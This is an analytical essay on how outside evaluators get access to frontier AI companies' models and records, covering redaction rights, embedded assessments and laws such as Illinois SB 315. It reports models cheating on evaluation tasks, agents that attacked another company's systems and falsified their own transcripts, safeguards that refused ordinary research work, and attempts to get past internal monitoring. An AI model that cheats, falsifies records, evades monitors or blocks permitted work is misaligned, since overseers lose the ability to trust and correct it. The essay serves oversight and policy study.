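The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit certain reports for approval. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the access was also broad enough to draw conclusions about the limits of the risk from AI agents inside these companies without the caveats earlier projects had needed. METR considers regular assessments of this kind much more promising than a review of each model release, at least for the risk that models act against their developers' wishes.

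However, any company could still leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the public report. If it had left, readers would never have learned that it had taken part. Each company could see METR's private report on it before deciding whether to stay.

Companies' withdrawals can distort the public record. Suppose METR assesses ten companies and finds serious problems at three. Two of those three leave, and so does one of the other seven, for unrelated reasons. The public report then covers seven companies and finds serious problems at one of them, or 14%, although the true figure is 30%. The report is accurate but gives readers too favourable a picture of the industry. Whether any company left the actual pilot is unknown, and METR's terms were designed to keep it that way.

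Companies could also remove or anonymise their own information. METR marked a deletion only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report had marked each deletion where it occurred, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate.

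METR says in the summary that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to deletions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

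METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible, since an evaluator shouldn't publish claims it can't support. But the choices all favoured the companies, and nothing in METR's account suggests that it was threatened into making them. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

The auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants for their fees. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although companies let it use their models for free. But it depends on those companies for access to the next model. With a right to use a shared interface, METR could have objected to more deletions without risking its next assessment. A same-tools rule would not stop companies from withdrawing silently, though, unless it also required them to take part and to stay in the process once it began.

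### Who got a model without safeguards

In June 2026, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw reasoning and received updated answers to key parts of the *Frontier Risk Report* questionnaire. OpenAI also supplied a guide to help outside assessors set up its Codex harness, which is a small step towards shared tools.

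Even this access did not produce a reliable measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR trusted neither figure, and based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

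METR also said that no traditional test like this could establish whether future models were merely getting better at evading OpenAI's monitors, because finding that out requires deep access to internal systems. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the check.

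Other researchers were meanwhile having trouble with the safeguards on public models. *Model access for third-parties* had predicted that these wouldn't hamper outsiders much, because no outside safety researcher seemed to be complaining, but several reported problems in the comments. One wrote that safeguards against hacking had become a "huge issue" for research on controlling AI agents, including work with Claude Opus 4.8, and that those on Claude Fable caused problematic refusals across a broader range of work. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, reported that Fable had blocked ordinary document review and strategy work reasonably often over about five days.

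These are a few anecdotes from people with a reason to comment, some from the first days after Fable's launch, and they don't show how much research the safeguards prevented. The same filters can also hinder evaluators. A METR employee wrote in the same discussion that always having to work with Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure how well AI can do AI research. Another commenter said that Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the strict filters on AI research.

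METR had not said publicly whether it had special access. The METR employee explained that the organisation had disclosed its level of access only for models whose evaluations it had published. Some commenters defended this secrecy, arguing that announcing special access would attract hackers and prompt other groups to demand the same, which might make companies less willing to grant it. Others replied that a company can easily turn down such requests, and that safety groups shouldn't make the companies' arguments for them. The second view is more persuasive for safeguards on AI research than for safeguards against hacking, because a stolen login could do much more harm in the hacking case.

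### Why developers limit access

By default, OpenAI gives outside evaluators the models it intends to release. It says it provides helpful-only versions or non-public information only when an evaluation requires them, because such access needs strict security. The concern has some basis, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI also reviews evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and check facts.

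OpenAI has also argued that some tests are impractical for outsiders. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to find out what an attacker might achieve. It asked outside experts to criticise these experiments instead of repeating them, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. OpenAI changed its training process in response to the review, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. A shared interface would remove much of the infrastructure problem, since evaluators could run the experiments on the developer's systems, though somebody would still have to pay for the computing.

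Staff time is another constraint. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its staff. A commenter with inside knowledge later described the difficulty as fairly mundane. METR needed a reliable connection that could handle heavy use, and Anthropic's engineers had to maintain one just for METR while the company was rebuilding the systems that ran its models. Both organisations also kept changing their contact people.

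This is a fair reason to limit access on request. But if METR had used the same connection as Anthropic's own testers, most of the extra work would have been controlling what METR could access.

### What the published cases leave out

The documented cases differ in depth, timing and control over publication.

| Evaluation | What the evaluators got | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 (Apollo Research and the UK institute) | The model before release | Less than a week | Findings appeared in Anthropic's own account of the model |
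| Opus 4 and 4.1 risk report, October 2025 (METR) | Unredacted documents, written answers, one staff interview | About ten weeks, after release | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 (METR) | The model with its reasoning, written assurances | Report dated 19 November | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 (METR) | Four companies' internal models with their reasoning, questionnaire answers | One-month window, not tied to a release | No veto, but companies could delete their information or leave |
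| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (METR) | Final and railfree versions with reasoning, a harness guide | Before release | OpenAI had to approve the text |

Access deepened over this period, though no law required companies to provide most of it. Evaluators' control over publication improved less steadily. In May 2026 METR published a report on four companies, none of which could veto it, but in June it again needed OpenAI's approval to publish. A developer that grants access voluntarily can offer different terms each time.

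Access also depends on the evaluator and the company. All 12 evaluations that METR lists as partnerships involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three it lists without company involvement covered Chinese models. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of the end of 2025, Google DeepMind often didn't name its outside testers, and Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent about outside assessment. It found no case of outsiders testing a Chinese model before release.

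Even a good agreement can lead to poor access in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists faults that evaluators have met when working through developers' APIs:

- usage limits too low for serious testing
- errors that appear only after a test has run for hours
- updates that change the model partway through an evaluation and make the earlier results useless
- weaker versions of the model that the provider substitutes without notice when its servers are busy

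Companies also often decline to promise that they won't train on an evaluator's questions. These problems may not be deliberate, and ordinary customers encounter some of them too. But a developer's own testers would presumably not tolerate a model that changed halfway through a test, and they might never find out that outside evaluators had to work with one.

Refusals of access are the largest gap in the record. Evaluators seldom publish them, and sometimes few people inside the evaluator's own organisation would know about them. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about its work on unreleased models, including which developer they are working with, and they discuss it under a codename. If a developer withdrew access halfway through, most of METR's staff might never hear of it. This secrecy protects the developer's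 plans, but it also prevents outsiders from working out what share of requests succeed.

A complete list of refusals would not include the access that evaluators never asked for. In the discussion of Fable's safeguards, the METR employee wrote that METR isn't very adversarial with the companies from day to day and doesn't request some kinds of access it could have. The employee didn't regard this as METR's main constraint at the time, as long as METR kept editorial control. Smaller groups with less standing may ask for even less.

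## Evaluators' experience of working inside the companies

An evaluator inside a company can follow up a surprising result by opening another log or talking to the person who built the system. In March 2026, a METR employee embedded at Anthropic spent three weeks examining some of the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents, and found gaps that outsiders would have missed. Several more embedded assessments have followed at Anthropic and OpenAI. These assessments are the closest anyone has come to trying access parity, although most gave evaluators less access than the companies' own staff had.

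### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the models had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, gives the results and an unusually full account of the investigators' working conditions.

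The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and the extra visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a different search. Some were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. Without the last visit, their report would have covered only the agents that OpenAI's first search had found.

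To check whether the records were complete, the investigators also picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. Most transcripts were missing a small part, and an unknown share ended early. The agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's staff presumably had the same gaps in their records, so employee-level access wouldn't have filled them.

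The 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, were too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of model time that OpenAI provided free. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

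Nearly all the other agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so giving the investigators exactly the same access as those researchers would have made no difference. Cutting off access to a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it meant that nobody could test explanations of the model's behaviour by running it again unless OpenAI restored access under tight security.

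The day before the parties agreed on terms, METR published a list of what such an investigation would need. The left column of the table follows the summary in The Decoder, a technology news site.

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The chance to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
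| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

The scope of the investigation probably limited its findings as much as the investigators' access did. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. OpenAI has said that related misbehaviour appeared in training as early as May, but the period under investigation began on 26 June, so even full access to documents from that period might not have shown how the problem started.

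OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators marked the important deletions, such as details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI had also agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, so readers know about the missing model and the narrow set of questions.

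OpenAI apparently found the experience acceptable, because it let outside evaluators in again. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to make such access permanent. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, he said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Nolan (2026) reported the promise the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Outsiders would then need a way to tell whether companies were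 doing what they said.

Amodei explained the change by saying that although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators partly solve this problem because they can look at what the company left out, but whether they can tell anyone about it depends on their contract.

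Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access, which Mowshowitz dates to the same day, 12 September. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea, but describe no commitment from either.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic, which had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was the first to act on its pledge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees work equipment and space in its offices. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 adds in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that they can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. But it can require them to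 remove certain sensitive information.

Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement wherever they can't see the evidence.

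METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much trust working inside a company can require. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development and ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

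METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the result was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

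These published numbers are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, so the rest of the evidence matters a great deal. But METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic did not redact the conclusions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

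That warning makes the deletions more serious. When experts could reasonably interpret the hidden evidence in different ways, other experts need to see it to judge whether METR interpreted it well. If the evidence were a single clear measurement, METR's description would be nearly as good as the number. A second evaluator with the same access could help, since it might interpret the same data differently.

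According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than embarrassment, especially from a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. A detailed account of how Anthropic had sped up its research could help competitors do the same. But the information that would help competitors most is also what Anthropic has the strongest commercial reason to keep secret, so outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular deletion.

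### What Anthropic told the public

The same access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public statements and what it had written privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had also publicly lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress.

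*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was more specific and put Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

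Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, and the company had admitted some uncertainty. But a reader told "not yet 2" could easily have imagined 1.3, and would have had no way of knowing that the private estimate was almost exactly at the line. (The figure compares Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI. METR's later estimate compares the improvement of its models with an earlier period, so the two figures of about 2 measure different things.)

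In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside evaluator with only the public report would have found it much harder to reach that second conclusion. This is probably the best evidence so far that access to internal documents can improve what the public learns, even if no one has lied.

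It also depended on Anthropic's permission. The private estimates were non-public information, so Anthropic could have removed them, but it chose to leave them in. If it had removed them, METR could have disclosed the deletion but could not have restored the figures.

The right to reveal deletions should discourage trivial ones, because a company that deletes a lot may draw more attention to the deletions than the evidence would have received. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both put the redactions in the headline or title of their coverage. But a company with a very damaging document would probably prefer a bad headline about redactions to a worse one about the document.

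### Four assessors at OpenAI

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. Each of the four assessors gets selected resources for an agreed project, instead of general access like an employee's.

Apollo Research's placement at OpenAI is the longest with a published length. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list of what Apollo Research will have access to in the first stage, which includes selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the researchers who can explain them.

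Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the deletions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

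The terms covering what employees say are more unusual. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo Research can verify this in the logs, it can use the finding, subject to the rules on confidential information. If the logs are missing, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm it first. A fair argument for this rule is that employees can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But evaluators talk to employees partly to learn things that the company's official account leaves out. When the only evidence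 is an employee's memory, the rule lets the company decide whether the public hears about what they said.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and see their raw reasoning. They can also read a selection of OpenAI's tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the company's written safety arguments, and run some tests of their own.

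Even when working inside OpenAI, Transluce has to request any further access, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The important improvement is that Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. A few reports like this would start to fill the gap that unpublished refusals have left in the public record.

OpenAI also prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Under Transluce's terms, the public wouldn't see results about a model like that, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get the complete, unredacted findings. This guards against managers burying a result, but it relies on the committee to act.

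METR's first project covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, examine checkpoints and records of misbehaviour, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Mowshowitz also quotes a preliminary agreement for a second assessment of OpenAI's monitors. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study the models' internals, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

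### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz argues that these agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He approves of the assessors and their projects, and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily. But he notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the stronger promise of 12 September, which suggests to him that the company is backing away from that promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

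Transluce says its arrangement with OpenAI "is not comparable to" employee-like access, so the criticism about access is correct for now. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR's staff have nearly the permissions of an internal team. The pledge could still be kept, because OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They haven't settled the details.

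A company with little experience of hosting evaluators can reasonably start small. The summer investigation began with a two-day visit and improved each time OpenAI brought the team back. It is less clear why a pilot must forbid publication about internal-only models, since OpenAI could already ask for any confidential detail to be removed.

OpenAI also reviews and approves the individual Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some vetting is unavoidable for people working near unreleased models, but this power would also let a company turn away a critic. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, and the published terms don't mention an outside body that could overrule the company.

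### Testing a company's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, before OpenAI's programme started, lists three ways embedded evaluations could fail. Evaluators might lack necessary access, they might have too few resources, or their findings might have little influence on what a company decides to build. As a remedy, Apollo Research proposes organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove and then report on publicly. It draws on independent auditing in other industries and describes the principles as a minimal starting point.

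Its pilot at OpenAI follows this design. The two organisations have agreed on four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Written claims make it harder for a company to respond to a bad finding by saying it never promised otherwise. They also help an evaluator work out how much evidence it needs. A single clear case would disprove the third claim, but supporting it takes far more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's agents complete ten million tasks inside the company, and Apollo Research reads a random 10,000 and finds no attempt at subversion. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, so there could still be up to 3,000 attempts among the ten million.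 Readers can do this calculation only if the report states how many tasks the evaluators examined and how they chose them. If OpenAI treated either fact as confidential, the public would learn that Apollo Research found no attempts but could not judge how thorough the search was.

Most of this evidence exists only inside the company. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks from the model's use inside the company, and can't show whether the company's monitors cover everything or how staff respond to alarms. But the claims still have to be the right ones. OpenAI's four claims don't cover, for example, whether the company would stop a training run if Apollo Research disproved one of them.

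### Who pays, and who chooses

Neither Transluce nor METR is taking payment for its work at OpenAI. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a developer's fee to survive. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally.

Operational independence is harder to achieve than financial independence. The evaluators work on the company's equipment, in its offices, and with its models. The $400,000 of model use at OpenAI came to about $67,000 a day. At that rate, 250 working days would cost nearly $17 million, almost a quarter of all the money METR had just raised. OpenAI also had to raise the usual limits on how fast the investigators could use the model. A company could slow an assessment just by leaving those limits in place.

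Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He reads the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, but thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. A firm that helps researchers debug their training runs can do valuable safety work, but it is not necessarily an independent judge of those runs, so it would be clearer to count Goodfire as a supplier.

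OpenAI has protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. But both companies still choose their evaluators, and the Gujarat trial gives some reason to worry about that even when evaluators aren't paid, because they still need to be invited back. Evaluators don't seem to have held back much in their reports so far. METR, for example, put its complaint about the redactions at the top of its published report.

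### Equal access without equal freedom

The published terms differ more in what evaluators can tell the public than in whether they can see anything useful.

| Assessment | What the evaluators can see | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Records that OpenAI supplies on request | Any non-public information |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Any non-public information |
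| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information; employees' statements without attestation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Non-public information; all results about internal-only models |

In each case the evaluators can tell readers when restrictions affected their conclusions. But the assessment with the most extensive access lost most of its best evidence before publication, because a right to delete "any non-public information" covers more of the findings as access improves. An evaluator who tests a public model from outside mostly learns things the company can't call secret, while nearly everything an evaluator learns inside is non-public.

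Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend a narrower right, limited to sensitive information. That would help, but someone would still have to decide what counts as sensitive. A referee with security clearance and no stake in the company could settle disputed deletions, perhaps by a deadline so that the report doesn't come out after the model is obsolete. Evaluators and the company could also agree in advance to always publish certain facts, such as how many transcripts the evaluators read and what share of known misbehaviour the monitors caught.

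None of these terms affects how the developer does its own testing. At Anthropic, METR's staff now use many of the same internal tools as the risk assessment team, so a broken tool may well affect both. This is the closest anyone has come to sharing tools in practice. But Anthropic hasn't promised to keep using those tools for its official results. If it moved important tests to another team with newer software, METR could keep its parity with the risk assessment team but no longer see those tests.

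Transluce's project also comes close, in a different way, because it examines the tests that OpenAI relies on. OpenAI chooses which of those tests Transluce can see, and it can replace them after the six weeks end. If Transluce finds that a test for deception misses obvious lies, OpenAI may well want to fix it. But OpenAI could also keep using the test, or use one that Transluce has never seen for its next release decision.

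## Current laws and commitments, and what a same-tools clause would add

The agreements between companies and evaluators are contracts that a company can decline to renew. Laws and public commitments now cover some of the same issues. Most of those in force or signed by early December 2026 call for some kind of outside review, and two set a standard for access. None requires a developer to run its own tests with the tools outsiders use.

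### What the texts require

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary code under a binding law | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
| Outside review | Yes, of models that pose systemic risks | No duty, but developers must publish their approach to it | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | Yes, by an auditor or evaluator |
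| Wording on access | "Adequate", "appropriate" | None | "All materials reasonably necessary" | No standard announced |
| Parity, or same tools for staff | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Main exceptions | Comparably safe models; no qualified evaluator available | Most duties spare developers with revenue of $500 million or less | The same revenue limit; security rules; redactions | Companies settle the details themselves |
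| Enforcement | Fines under the EU's AI Act | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The European code has the most detailed wording on access. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A company can sign the code to show how it complies, though Meta declined to in 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

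Signatories to the code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the code's examples of adequate access, which include a model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also lists two exceptions, which let a company skip outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Good evaluators are scarce, and a company could make one harder to find by offering terms that few would accept.

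The standard for "appropriate" measures in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has three grades. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match black-box access to "best practice", grey-box access to "the state of the art", and white-box access to "more innovative" processes. Under the code's introductory principles, appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", so if this matching is right, black-box testing will often fall short. But the matching is the researchers' own, and the Commission could interpret "appropriate" differently. Even under a generous interpretation, a developer could give outsiders adequate tools and its own staff better ones.

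California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has weaker requirements on outside evaluation. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess them. A developer that rarely uses third parties could still comply by saying so. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It adds that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

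### An audit of compliance in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law closely follows California's definitions and structure. The law also requires a yearly independent audit, which has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

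The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

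What counts as necessary depends on the audit's purpose, which is to check compliance with the Act and the company's own framework. In the invented hacking case, where a short time limit cut the model's score to 31 of 100, the company ran the test it had promised and reported the score correctly, which is what the auditor would check. The auditor might reasonably ask to see the logs, but would struggle to argue that rerunning the test with a longer limit was necessary to judge compliance, so a company could pass the audit with a faulty test.

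Illinois could also find it hard to punish a company for giving its auditor poor access. The Act sets penalties for failing to have an audit done as the law requires, but lists no separate penalty for withholding materials or providing them late. The attorney general would have to argue that a badly obstructed audit didn't count as an audit. No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report either, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows.

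Under the Act, a same-tools rule could become enforceable without a new law if a large developer wrote into its own framework that it would run all official tests through an interface shared with evaluators. From 2028, a large developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty in Illinois, as it already can in California. The Illinois auditor would also check every year whether the developer was keeping its promise. The developer could later drop the promise, but in Illinois it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. As far as public documents show, no developer has made such a promise.

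### An accord without an access standard

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page text: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

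The accord itself had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to two. They would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

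The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, thinks this could let two companies meet the same commitment with very different degrees of rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord would seem to accept both an auditor who checks that a monitoring policy exists and one who spends three weeks attacking the monitor.

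The proposed FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem by relying on licensed verification bodies. A licence can establish that a body is competent and independent, and a regulator can withdraw it if the body is too lenient with its clients. But a licence doesn't ensure that the body has working tools, so such a bill would need separate terms on access. DLA Piper also lists the "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft from two federal legislators, among the places where independent audits are being considered.

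### A draft clause

The following clause illustrates what legislators could add to a law like Illinois's. All its numbers are open to argument.

> 1. A large frontier developer must run its official evaluations and official monitoring through a shared interface. Work is official if the developer publishes the result, gives it to a public body, or relies on it as a reason to release a model, use it widely inside the company or remove a safeguard. A developer may act on a warning from any tool.
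> 2. The regulator must authorise evaluators that meet published standards of competence, independence and security, and must assign them to developers.
> 3. Authorised evaluators must have the same model versions, functions, records, documentation, computing allowances, waiting times and repairs as the staff who do official work. They may change settings and add tests.
> 4. The developer may restrict access as far as security requires if it gives written reasons and accepts the same restriction on its own official work. The regulator may approve a difference between evaluators' access and staff access.
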